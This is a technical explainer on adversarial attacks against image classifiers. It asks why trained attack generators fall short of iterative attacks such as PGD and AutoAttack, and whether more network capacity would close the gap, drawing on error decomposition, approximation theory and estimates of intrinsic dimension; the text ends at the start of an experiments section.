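# Why trained generators of adversarial examples fall short of iterative white-box attacks, and whether more capacity helps

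## Trained attack generators, iterative attacks and the shortfall between them

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier. For example, every pixel in a photograph of a truck might change by an amount too small to notice, and the classifier then labels the photograph "bird". An attacker with access to the classifier's internals can search for such a change separately for each image by following the gradient of the classifier's error. Alternatively, the attacker can train a second neural network, called an attack generator, to turn any image into an adversarial one in a single pass.

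A trained generator produces adversarial examples much faster than an iterative attack, but they are usually less effective, even against the classifier it was trained to attack. The generator may be too small, in which case a wider or deeper one should catch up. Training may also fail to find the best attacks that a network of that size could produce. The generator may work well only on its training images, or it may lack information available to an iterative attack, which searches separately for each image. More capacity would help with some of these problems but not others.

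### Attacks that follow the gradient

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its true label. The loss $L(f(x),y)$ is a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. It is usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that $f$ gives to $y$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, subject to a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$: no single input value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the customary budget is 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 0.03. For one input, then, the attacker's problem is

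$$\max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every pixel } j}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,y).$$

A white-box attack can compute the gradient of this loss for each input it attacks. The gradient holds one number per pixel, which tells how fast the loss climbs as that pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the signs of these numbers and takes one step of full size:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

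If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other step within the budget would do better. Real classifiers are not linear, and the gradient at $x$ soon stops being a good guide. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big).$$

For example, a pixel has an original value of 0.50, the budget is 0.03, the step size is 0.01, and earlier steps have brought the pixel to 0.525. The attacker runs the altered image through the classifier, computes the loss, and backpropagates to get the gradient, which is positive for this pixel. The step raises the pixel to 0.535, which exceeds the budget, so the projection $\Pi$ clips it to 0.53. All other pixels move at the same time by the same rule, and the next step starts from the new image.

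*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established PGD as the reference attack. An attacker can start it from several random points within the perturbation budget and keep the best result. Some papers use the names PGM, iFGSM or "basic iterative method" for the same procedure or a close variant. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, so a hundred steps from each of five starting points take a thousand passes per image.

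### Training a network to attack

A generator moves that cost into training. It is a feed-forward network whose parameters $\theta$ are the same for all inputs. Call its raw output $h_\theta(x)$, with one number per input value. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the perturbation

$$G_\theta(x)=\varepsilon\,\tanh\big(h_\theta(x)\big)$$

always respects the budget and needs no projection. Each training step adds these perturbations to a batch of inputs, passes the sums through the classifier, whose own weights stay frozen, and adjusts $\theta$ so as to raise the average loss

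$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f(x_i+G_\theta(x_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

By the chain rule, each input's contribution to the generator's parameter update starts with the gradient of the loss with respect to the attacked input, which a PGD step also uses. PGD uses this gradient to change one image, while generator training backpropagates it through $G$ to adjust parameters shared by all the images. After training, the attacker no longer needs the classifier's gradient, so the attack is called "semi-white-box".

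Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, introduced trained generators of this kind. Unlike most later work, they penalised the distance between the original and altered images instead of fixing a hard budget, used tanh to keep pixels within the valid range, and trained a separate network for each wrong class they wanted the classifier to output. The method needed no true labels because the training signal came from the classifier's own outputs. They cited a precedent in artistic style transfer, where one research group had altered each picture by gradient descent and another had then trained a network to do the same in one pass.

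This approach is called amortisation. One trained network predicts the solutions to many related optimisation problems, which spreads the computation used in training over all of them. In an example from statistical modelling of images, *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) reports that a network needs 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 problems that take 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality. Amos distinguishes two ways to train such a network. One is to raise the objective directly, as in the formula above. The other is to collect solutions from a conventional solver and train the network to reproduce them, typically by minimising the squared distance. *GENADA* (2026), a recent generator for time series, has a version of each kind, and the second learns to imitate iFGSM.

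Imitation has a known weakness when a problem has many good solutions, as attacks do. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from different random starts reach similar losses at widely separated perturbations, nearly at right angles to one another. The loss dips along the straight line between two of them. A network that minimises squared distance to several such perturbations will drift towards their average, where the attack is weaker. Training the network to raise the classifier's loss directly avoids this, because the network can produce any one of the good perturbations.

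### Why exact search sets a ceiling

Whatever the parameters $\theta$, the generator's perturbation for an input is one of the perturbations that the budget allows. Its loss on that input cannot exceed the maximum over all of them. Averaging over inputs preserves the inequality, and since it holds for every $\theta$ it holds for the best one:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x+G_\theta(x)),y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

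Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and labels, and $\delta$ ranges over the perturbations within the budget. The attacker chooses a separate $\delta$ for each input on the right-hand side but must use the same $\theta$ for every input on the left.

A toy case shows where a gap can come from. Suppose there are two images of one pixel each. As the perturbation goes from $-\varepsilon$ to $+\varepsilon$, the loss rises linearly from 0 to 2 on the first image and falls linearly from 2 to 0 on the second. Searching separately for each image's perturbation reaches a loss of 2 on both. A simple generator that outputs the same perturbation for every input has an average loss of 1, whichever perturbation it outputs. A generator that can output a different perturbation for each image can also reach 2 on both.

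So the gap comes from the limits of the network, not from using a single function for all inputs. One function of the input and its label, the best-attack map, assigns to each pair the worst perturbation within the budget, and a lemma in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) shows that this map attains the right-hand side exactly. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equality for an attacker who pays a penalty for distance instead of having a hard budget. The equality requires measurability, a technical condition that ensures the averages are well defined. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) handles this condition with a separate measurable map for each label. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues call the amount by which a given map falls below the right-hand side its "adversarial error". This error is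 never negative, and it measures the shortfall directly.

The same ceiling holds if one counts misclassified inputs instead of averaging the loss. But cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a generator trained on it can raise its average loss by making images that already fool the classifier even more wrong, while other images stay correctly classified. PGD optimizes a separate perturbation for each image, so it doesn't have to trade one image against another. A generator can therefore look better on average loss than on accuracy under attack, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right.

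The inequality allows a generator to beat PGD, because PGD is not an exact search. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues construct a two-dimensional example in which gradient ascent from two starting points ends at two different local maxima, and swapping the end points would have raised the attacker's total. They therefore let each input in a batch try the end points that the search found for the others. Amos says that a trained network may do well where a gradient-based solver does poorly, because the network draws on information from other instances of the problem.

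### How near PGD comes to the ceiling

The loss that an attack such as PGD reaches is only a lower bound on the maximum loss. A generator's shortfall against PGD is therefore at most its shortfall against the true maximum. Computing that maximum is hard. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that attacking ReLU classifiers is NP-hard in the worst case.

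The original case for PGD was empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist that such a search would miss.

Later in 2017, Carlini, Katz and colleagues tested this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* using a formal verifier, a program that can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input. Verifiers at the time could handle only very small networks, so the researchers used a classifier of handwritten MNIST digits with three layers of 24 neurons. For ten images and nine wrong labels each, they compared the smallest perturbation that the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack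 found with the provably smallest one. When perturbations were measured by the largest change to any pixel, the verifier finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the smallest possible ones 0.038, a gap of about 12 per cent. On an adversarially trained version of the network, which had learned from attacked images to resist them, the verifier finished 81 cases and the gap was again about 12 per cent.

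The averages hide many cases in which the true minimum distance was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the attack had found. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to the attack's first steps, which led away from the best solution and into an inferior local optimum. Adding random steps at the start helped little. The experiment is old and used a tiny network, a different iterative attack, and distance instead of loss at a fixed budget as the measure, but other studies have also found that iterative attacks miss adversarial examples. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) shows an image of an eight that withstood 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts, although an exact solver found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify it as a two. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural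 Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, applied exact methods to networks with over 100,000 ReLUs and found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did. Marro and Lombardi pooled seven attacks and kept the best result for each input. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the pool overestimated the exact distance by only 2 to 5 per cent on average.

On larger classifiers, the more common problem has been badly configured PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that a fixed step size lets the search stall on a plateau, and that the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero when a classifier is very confident. Sometimes it becomes exactly zero in computer arithmetic, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) halves the step size whenever progress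 slows and then restarts from the best point so far. They also used a second loss, built from ratios of differences between the classifier's raw scores, whose gradient does not shrink as confidence grows. They combined APGD with two other attacks into an ensemble, AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 published defences. Nearly all were less robust than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

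AutoAttack is the standard in 2025 and 2026. It combines four attacks: APGD on the cross-entropy, APGD aimed at particular wrong classes, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack. PGD with random restarts is still widely used as a simpler reference, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes it as the standard for budgets of this type. Researchers also trim AutoAttack to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, leaves out FAB, which had posed no threat to the classifiers it evaluates, and cuts the steps from 100 to 40.

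Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that a fixed ensemble does not show how close it comes to the worst case. They ran a large pool of attacks on 30 robust classifiers, took the best result for each image as the "attack frontier", and scored AutoAttack against it over the whole range of budgets. When the limit was on the change per pixel, AutoAttack reached between 98.3 and 99.9 per cent of the frontier, depending on the classifier. The frontier is only the best that known attacks can do, so this is again a one-sided bound, but it suggests that AutoAttack is unlikely to fail badly as a benchmark.

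How far a generator falls short depends on which PGD variant it is compared with. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked one CIFAR-10 classifier with plain and targeted versions of APGD, a PGD variant. The plain version left 70.28 per cent of images correctly classified. The targeted version left 67.29 per cent but took seven times as long. A generator three points short of the plain version would be about six points short of the targeted one. Most generator papers use plain PGD with a modest number of steps as the baseline, which makes the generator's shortfall look smaller than it would against a stronger attack.

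### Where the loss of strength can arise

Statistical learning theory has a standard way to divide the error of a trained network, and it carries over to attacks once the signs change from minimising to maximising. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, set it out in general form. Let $V^*$ be the average of the per-input maxima, $V(\theta)$ the average loss that the generator reaches with parameters $\theta$, $V_n(\theta)$ the same average over the $n$ training inputs only, and $\hat\theta$ the parameters at which training ends. Then

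$$V^*-V(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\underbrace{V^*-\sup_\theta V(\theta)}_{\text{approximation}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sup_\theta V_n(\theta)-V_n(\hat\theta)}_{\text{optimisation}}\;+\;\underbrace{2\,\sup_\theta\big|V(\theta)-V_n(\theta)\big|}_{\text{generalisation}}.$$

Approximation error remains even for the best generator of the given architecture. Optimisation error arises because training does not find the best parameters for the training inputs. Generalisation error arises because the training inputs are only a sample. "Sup" means the highest value that any $\theta$ can reach or approach.

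PGD uses the true label $y$ at every step, but many generators receive only the image $x$. This adds a part to the approximation error that the general theory does not list separately and that a larger network cannot remove: the difference between the best-attack map, which depends on $x$ and $y$, and the best function of $x$ alone. If the image determines the label, this part is zero in principle, because a function of $x$ can work out $y$ first. It is positive for ambiguous images, such as a scrawl that one writer meant as a 4 and another as a 9. Even for clear images, the generator has to use some of its capacity and training to recognise the label, which adds to the approximation or optimisation error. Training two generators that differ only in whether they receive the label would measure the effect of omitting it with little extra work.

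PGD has access to the classifier's gradient at every step, and a generator does not. If the classifier is frozen, the gradient is a fixed function of $x$ and $y$, so a generator that receives both has enough information to determine the gradient and lacks only the computation. If the classifier's weights change during the generator's training, $x$ and $y$ no longer determine the gradient, so the generator lacks information as well.

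Underfitting means performing poorly even on the training inputs. It can result from approximation error, when even a perfectly trained generator is too small, or from optimisation error, such as when a generator of ample size is trained with a poor learning rate. Discussions of weak generators often ask whether the problem is underfitting or optimisation, but this treats a symptom and one of its causes as alternatives. The two causes need different remedies, and training loss alone is not enough to tell them apart.

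Theory offers limited help in telling the three errors apart. Two of the three families of analysis that Jiao and colleagues review assume that the optimisation error is zero. The third covers all three errors, but only for networks with a special parallel structure, trained with a particular algorithm. For the generators people actually train, the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Telling the causes apart

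Running both PGD and the generator on training and held-out images isolates the generator's generalisation error. Suppose PGD reaches an average loss of 6 on each set, while the generator reaches 4 on its training images and 3.8 on held-out images. Of the generator's 2.2 shortfall on held-out images, 0.2 comes from generalisation error and 2 from underfitting, which this comparison cannot break down further.

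A second test is to train the generator on only about ten images. Amos notes that generator training becomes ordinary gradient ascent when there is a single image and the "network" simply outputs its own parameters. Shrinking the training set therefore brings the generator's task closer to PGD's. A generator that cannot match PGD on ten images probably has a fault in its output layer, loss or learning rate. For example, a tanh output may saturate, because strong attacks push many pixels to the limit of the budget, and tanh approaches its limits only where its slope, and therefore the training signal, is close to zero. Success on ten images rules out such faults but is weak evidence that the same network can handle fifty thousand.

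Training for longer tests for optimisation error. If the loss on the training images keeps rising, the earlier run stopped short of what the architecture allows. A plateau is harder to interpret, because training may have reached the best parameters or merely stalled. The natural next step is to retrain from a new random initialisation or with a different learning-rate schedule.

The attacker can also run a few PGD steps starting from the generator's output. If the loss jumps, the output was not near a local maximum, and the size of the jump measures how much a little extra computation per image improves the attack. If the steps gain almost nothing while PGD from a random start reaches a much higher loss, the generator's output led to a poor local maximum. Neither result distinguishes approximation error from optimisation error, because a network that is too small and one that is badly trained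 can each produce either result.

Widening the generator is the easiest test of capacity to misread, though it seems the most direct. A larger class of functions lowers the approximation error but can raise the generalisation error, as *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains for learning in general, so generators of different widths should be compared on the training images. Extra width can also make the training problem easier. Amos mentions work that deliberately exploits this by searching over the parameters of an oversized network instead of over the solutions directly. If a wider generator attacks better, the narrower one may have been unable to represent the stronger attack, or training may only have failed to find it.

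Finding better parameters for a small generator proves that it suffers from optimisation error, whether they come from a luckier initialisation, a longer run, imitation of a wider generator or any other method. But no number of failed runs can prove that better parameters do not exist.

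## What universal approximation says about attack generators

A theorem can prove that good parameters exist even if no training run has found them. The best-known example is the universal approximation theorem. It applies to any continuous function on a compact (here, closed and bounded) set, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. For any error $\eta>0$, some feed-forward network with one hidden layer comes within $\eta$ of the function at every point of the set. The hidden layer must be wide enough, and its activation function must not be a polynomial, a condition that ReLU, tanh and the other usual choices meet. The theorem doesn't give a formula for the width or a method for finding the weights.

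If the best-attack map is continuous in the image for each label, a wide enough generator that receives the label can output a perturbation within $\eta$ of the best one for every image. If a change of $\eta$ in the perturbation also changes the loss by at most $C\eta$, the loss the generator achieves is within $C\eta$ of the best attack's on every image, and a wider network can make this gap arbitrarily small.

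However, best-attack maps are often discontinuous. Suppose the strongest attack on a photograph of a truck makes the classifier output "bird", and someone gradually edits the photograph until an attack towards "car" becomes stronger. At the point where the strongest attack switches, both attacks reach the same loss, so the map has two possible values. Just beyond that point, the best perturbation is a very different pattern of pixels, although the photograph has barely changed.

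### A best attack that jumps

The effect of a jump in the best perturbation can be calculated exactly in a one-dimensional example. Let the loss on an attacked input be $|x+\delta|$, the absolute error of a regression model $f(x)=x$ whose correct answer is always 0. The inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$ and the budget $\varepsilon$ is at most 1. Moving the input away from zero maximizes the loss, so the best perturbation is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$ and the highest loss is $|x|+\varepsilon$. At $x=0$, the perturbations $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ are equally good.

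A generator with a single tanh unit, $G(x)=\varepsilon\tanh(kx)$, can come close to this. The weight $k$ sets how steeply the output passes from $-\varepsilon$ to $+\varepsilon$. This generator also moves inputs away from zero, so its loss is $|x|+\varepsilon\tanh(k|x|)$ and its shortfall is $\varepsilon(1-\tanh(k|x|))$. The average shortfall over all inputs is

$$\varepsilon\int_0^1\big(1-\tanh(kx)\big)\,dx=\varepsilon\Big(1-\frac{\ln\cosh k}{k}\Big)\approx\frac{\varepsilon\ln 2}{k}.$$

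The last step uses $\ln\cosh k=k-\ln 2+\ln(1+e^{-2k})$, whose final term is negligible unless $k$ is small. The average shortfall is about $0.069\,\varepsilon$ at $k=10$ and $0.0069\,\varepsilon$ at $k=100$.

A larger $k$ does not reduce the shortfall on the worst input. The generator outputs 0 at $x=0$, so its shortfall there is $\varepsilon$ for every $k$. Every continuous generator within the budget has a shortfall of at least $\varepsilon$ on some input. To see why, consider the attacked input $s(x)=x+G(x)$. It is at most $-1+\varepsilon$ at $x=-1$, which is not positive, and at least $1-\varepsilon$ at $x=1$, which is not negative. Since $s$ is continuous, it must equal zero at some input $x_0$ between them. The generator's loss there is 0, while the best attack reaches $|x_0|+\varepsilon$, so the shortfall is at least $\varepsilon$. For example, a generator that always outputs $+\varepsilon$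 matches the best attack on positive inputs, but it moves $x=-\varepsilon$ to zero and falls short by $2\varepsilon$ there.

So in this example, no continuous generator can be uniformly close to the best attack, however wide it is, though it can be close on average. But a 2026 error bound for time-series generators assumes uniform closeness.

How much a jump matters in practice depends on where it lies. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and an input counts as fooled if its loss exceeds 0.5. The best attack leaves 40 per cent of inputs unfooled, and the generator with $k=10$ leaves 40.007 per cent. The difference is small because the jump lies where the loss is lowest, and neither attack can fool an input there. A jump can matter more in classification. If an image lies within the budget of two wrong classes, a continuous generator that switches between them may pass through perturbations that reach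 neither.

A wide enough generator can keep the average shortfall from jumps small in general, not only in this example. By Lusin's theorem, a standard result about measurable functions, any bounded measurable map agrees with some continuous map except on inputs of total probability $p$, where $p$ can be as small as one likes. A wide enough generator can come within $\eta$ of that continuous map. Its average shortfall is then at most $C\eta$ from the inputs where the two maps agree, plus $p$ times the largest possible difference in loss from the rest. Enough capacity can therefore make the approximation error in the average loss arbitrarily small for a fixed classifier with a continuous loss, provided that the generator receives the label. It remains open how much capacity is enough.

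### Attacks as the end points of a flow

Lusin's theorem gives no estimate of the network's size. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack*, obtained a rate by describing the attack map more closely. They let the steps of a gradient attack shrink to zero, so the attacked input moves continuously, with velocity equal to the gradient of $F(x)=L(f(x),y)$. When a pixel reaches the limit of its budget, they set its component of the velocity to zero while the other pixels keep moving. At a saddle point the gradient vanishes although the loss still rises in some direction, so they add a small push nearby to keep the input moving. The perturbation for $x$ is the endpoint of this motion minus $x$.

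For linear models, the flow ends at the FGSM perturbation, which is the optimal attack. In logistic regression with two classes, that perturbation depends only on the label, so a generator that receives the label only has to learn two constants. In linear regression, the perturbation changes sign where the prediction equals the target, as in the example with $|x|$.

For other classifiers, the flow divides the input space into regions. Without a budget to stop them, all the inputs in one region would flow to the same critical point, where the gradient is zero. Haldar and Song argue that within a region, the end point varies with the starting point as smoothly as the gradient allows. The attack map can jump at the borders between regions. Haldar and Song call such a map piecewise Hölder, after a standard measure of smoothness.

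They also present a theorem that this flow gives the best attack within the budget. It requires the loss to be twice differentiable almost everywhere and to have finitely many critical points, separated from each other by at least the size of the budget. Each critical point must be non-degenerate, meaning that the matrix of second derivatives there is invertible. But in the proof they check only the first- and second-order conditions for a constrained maximum, which identify a local maximum that may not be the highest one within the budget.

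Gradient flow can miss the highest loss within the budget, as a cubic example shows. Suppose the loss near the input is $F(x)=x^2-x^3$ and the budget is 0.5. The critical points, 0 and 2/3, are non-degenerate and further apart than the budget. At $x=0.1$ the gradient is positive, so the flow moves right until the budget stops it at 0.6, where the loss is 0.144. The loss is higher, 0.224, at the left end of the allowed interval, −0.4. The flow can't get there because it only increases the loss, and moving left from 0.1 lowers the loss until $x=0$.

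The conditions on critical points are also hard to meet for real classifiers. A ReLU classifier's raw scores are linear within each of many small regions of the input space, so with ten classes, the second-derivative matrix of the cross-entropy has rank at most nine there. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so any critical point inside such a region is degenerate. The flow's equation for a per-pixel budget is also a problem because, as written, it holds a pixel at its limit permanently, even if the gradient later reverses. PGD would let the pixel move back.

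So the flow is closer to an idealised PGD run from a single starting point than to the best attack. The match is loose, because PGD steps along the signs of the gradient and can take a different path to a different maximum. Still, a generator that reproduced the flow would be roughly as strong as a simple iterative attack, so it is useful to know how many parameters it would need.

### How the number of parameters grows

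The rate depends on the smoothness $\omega$ of the attack map inside a region and on the intrinsic dimension $d$ of the data. At $\omega=1$, the perturbation changes at most in proportion to the change in the input, and at $\omega=2$ the same holds for the perturbation's first derivatives. The number of boxes of side $s$ needed to cover the data grows like $s^{-d}$ as $s$ shrinks. For images with $D$ pixel values, $d$ may be far below $D$ because most combinations of pixel values never occur.

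Haldar and Song prove that some ReLU network of fixed depth comes within $\eta$ of a piecewise smooth map everywhere outside an exceptional set of inputs. If $N$ is the number of non-zero parameters and $p$ the probability of the exceptional set, then

$$N\approx C_1\,\eta^{-d/\omega},\qquad p\le C_2\,\eta^{1/\omega}.$$

Both exponents come from counting boxes. On a box of side $s$ that touches no border, a Taylor polynomial matches the map to within a constant times $s^\omega$, so an error of $\eta$ requires $s$ of order $\eta^{1/\omega}$. Covering the data takes about $s^{-d}$ boxes, or $\eta^{-d/\omega}$, and each needs a fixed number of parameters. The proof does not bound the error on boxes that touch a border. A border has dimension $D-1$, so about $s^{-(D-1)}$ boxes touch it, each with volume $s^D$. Their total volume is of order $s$, or $\eta^{1/\omega}$.

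The method builds on *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019), which obtained rates that depend on $d$ and the smoothness but not on $D$. Haldar and Song added the jumps and the exceptional set.

The rate is mild in two dimensions ($d=2$). With $\omega=1$, halving the error takes four times as many parameters, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. With $\omega=2$, halving the error takes twice as many parameters, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10 times as many.

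Greater smoothness does not help with the exceptional set, whose probability falls like $N^{-1/d}$ in the number of parameters $N$, whatever $\omega$ is. Halving that probability therefore takes $2^d$ times as many parameters. For attacks with a per-pixel budget, the exceptional set is likely to be the harder part of the approximation. A strong attack changes most pixels by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, so the map is nearly constant inside each region and is hard to approximate mainly at the borders. The criterion is also strict, because an image counts as exceptional if even one pixel of its perturbation comes too close to a jump, although one wrong pixel hardly weakens an attack.

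The argument for the bound on $p$ also has a gap. Haldar and Song bound the volume of the discarded boxes and infer that their probability is equally small. That inference holds if the data have a bounded density over the whole $D$-dimensional space, but data with $d$ below $D$ occupy zero volume and have no such density. If all the inputs lay on a line in the plane and a border ran along the same line, the discarded boxes would contain every input even as their total area shrank to zero. If the borders cut across the data, the same counting with $d$ in place of $D$ would give the stated rate, but the theorem does not require them to.

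### The intrinsic dimension of image data

For image data, the parameter rate depends heavily on $d$. Pope, Zhu and colleagues estimated $d$ from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021). In $d$ dimensions, the number of data points within a distance $r$ grows like $r^d$, so when $d$ is large, the tenth neighbour is hardly further away than the first. Using 3 to 20 neighbours per image, they estimated $d$ at 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

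The method assumes that the data are evenly spread within each small neighbourhood. To check it on realistic pictures, Pope and colleagues generated dog photographs with BigGAN, a network that turns random numbers into images, and let only ten of those numbers vary. The estimates were near ten. They also trained classifiers to tell two dog breeds apart in generated images. As the number of free inputs rose from 16 to 128, the classifiers needed more training images to reach the same test error. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side made little difference to the number needed. This supports using $d$ instead of $D$ in such rates, although the experiment tested classifiers, not attack generators.

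The estimates are probably too low. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) tested the same type of estimator and two related ones on spheres of known dimension between 10 and 40. All three underestimated the dimension, and the error grew with the dimension. Their own estimator recovered the true values, and it gave higher estimates than the others for MNIST digits and for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. Estimates also vary between classes. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) obtained between 16 and 34 for CIFAR-10 birds and between 22 and 59 for ImageNet butterflies, depending on the variant of their method.

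Estimates from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, are far higher. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports between 66 and 120 for the ten MNIST digits. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based values of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes the earlier maximum-likelihood values as severe underestimates. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight estimators on the digit 1 alone, with results ranging from 7.9 to 84.7.

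Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ong and colleagues point out that noise spreads the data over the whole ambient space. If every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image has a little independent noise, the $d$ in the theorem is, strictly speaking, 3,072, and using a lower value means ignoring variation below some scale.

The table shows how quickly the requirements grow. The parameter columns give $2^{d/\omega}$, the factor by which the parameter count must rise to halve the error in the perturbation. The last column is about training inputs and comes from a second theorem.

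| Intrinsic dimension | Data with such an estimate | Parameters, $\omega=1$ | Parameters, $\omega=2$ | Training inputs, $\omega=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Points in the plane | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | MNIST, low estimate | 128 | 11 | 23 |
| 13 | MNIST, higher nearest-neighbour estimate; CIFAR-10, low estimate | 8,192 | 91 | 181 |
| 26 | CIFAR-10, higher estimate; ImageNet, low estimate | 67 million | 8,192 | 16,384 |
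| 43 | ImageNet, higher estimate | 8.8 trillion | 3 million | 5.9 million |
| 66 | MNIST digit 1, diffusion estimate | $7\times10^{19}$ | 8.6 billion | 17 billion |

At $d=26$ and $\omega=1$, a generator with a million parameters would need 67 trillion to halve its error if it followed this rate. If generators for CIFAR-10 behaved this way, widening them would barely reduce their error.

A particular map may need far fewer parameters than these factors suggest, because the theorem gives a number that is enough for every map of the stated smoothness, including the most irregular ones. In the example with $|x|$, one tanh unit was enough, and increasing its weight reduced the average shortfall without adding parameters. A network whose layers carry out the steps of an iterative attack also avoids the generic rate, because it computes each perturbation instead of piecing the map together from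 boxes.

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ are also unknown, so the rate cannot be used to work out how large a generator must be to reach a given error. Judging by the proof, they could be enormous. The proof sorts the boxes into as many as $5^D$ groups, about $10^{2147}$ for CIFAR-10. It also makes the side of each box proportional to $1/D$, which at $d=26$ multiplies the number of boxes by $3072^{26}$, or about $10^{90}$. These figures reflect a loose method of counting. No real generator is close to that size, so the theorem alone cannot explain why existing generators succeed or show that they are too small.

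### How many training inputs the theory requires

The second theorem concerns a generator and a classifier that train against each other on $n$ examples. It bounds the generator's expected shortfall for any classifier in the class. Up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, the shortfall falls like

$$n^{-2/(2+d/\omega)}.$$

If the classifier is harder to approximate than the attack, the classifier's ratio of dimension to smoothness replaces $d/\omega$. The number of parameters must also grow with $n$, so the bound combines approximation error with generalisation error.

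With $d=2$ and $\omega=1$, the exponent is $-1/2$, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many examples. At $d=26$, the exponent is $-1/14$. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this gives a factor of $50{,}000^{-1/14} \approx 0.46$, compared with 0.0045 at $d=2$. An unknown constant multiplies both factors.

For attacks with a per-pixel budget, even these rates are probably optimistic. Haldar and Song assume that the loss shortfall grows at most like the square of the error in the perturbation, plus a term for the exceptional set. The square is right near a smooth maximum inside the budget, where the gradient is zero. But strong attacks push most pixels to the limit, where the loss would keep rising with a larger budget, and there the shortfall is proportional to the error itself. In the example with $|x|$, which violates the assumption, a generator that outputs 99 per cent of the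 best perturbation for every input falls short by 1 per cent of $\varepsilon$, and one that outputs 99.9 per cent falls short by 0.1 per cent. The error and the shortfall both shrink by a factor of 10, whereas a square law would require the shortfall to shrink by a factor of 100.

The term for the exceptional set is also optimistic. It raises the set's probability to the power $2\omega$, so with $\omega=1$ a set containing 1 per cent of the inputs contributes in proportion to 0.01 per cent. If the generator fails on those inputs by a fixed amount, their true contribution to the average is proportional to 1 per cent.

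The theorem also assumes that training comes very close to the best generator of the chosen size, and closer still as $n$ grows. This leaves out almost all of the optimisation error, since gradient ascent may not find good parameters in a reasonable time even when they exist. For example, when $k$ is large in the single tanh unit, the gradient of its average loss with respect to $k$ is about $\varepsilon\ln 2/k^2$. Plain gradient ascent with a fixed learning rate therefore increases $k$ only as the cube root of the number of steps. Since the shortfall is proportional to $1/k$, reducing it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many steps. This happens even though the architecture can represent arbitrarily good attacks and there is no local optimum in the way. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales its steps when gradients are small, would avoid much of this slowdown, but the theory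 does not cover the choice of optimiser.

### Experiments in two dimensions and on small regression data

Haldar and Song tested learned attacks on four artificial classification problems with two-dimensional inputs, which they call circles, streaks, moons and polynomials. The generator received the label and had an encoder shared by all classes, a separate decoder for each class, and a small network that set the size of the perturbation. The classifier and generator trained for 100 epochs, with one generator step for each classifier step. Perturbations were limited to 0.2, either per coordinate or in Euclidean distance.

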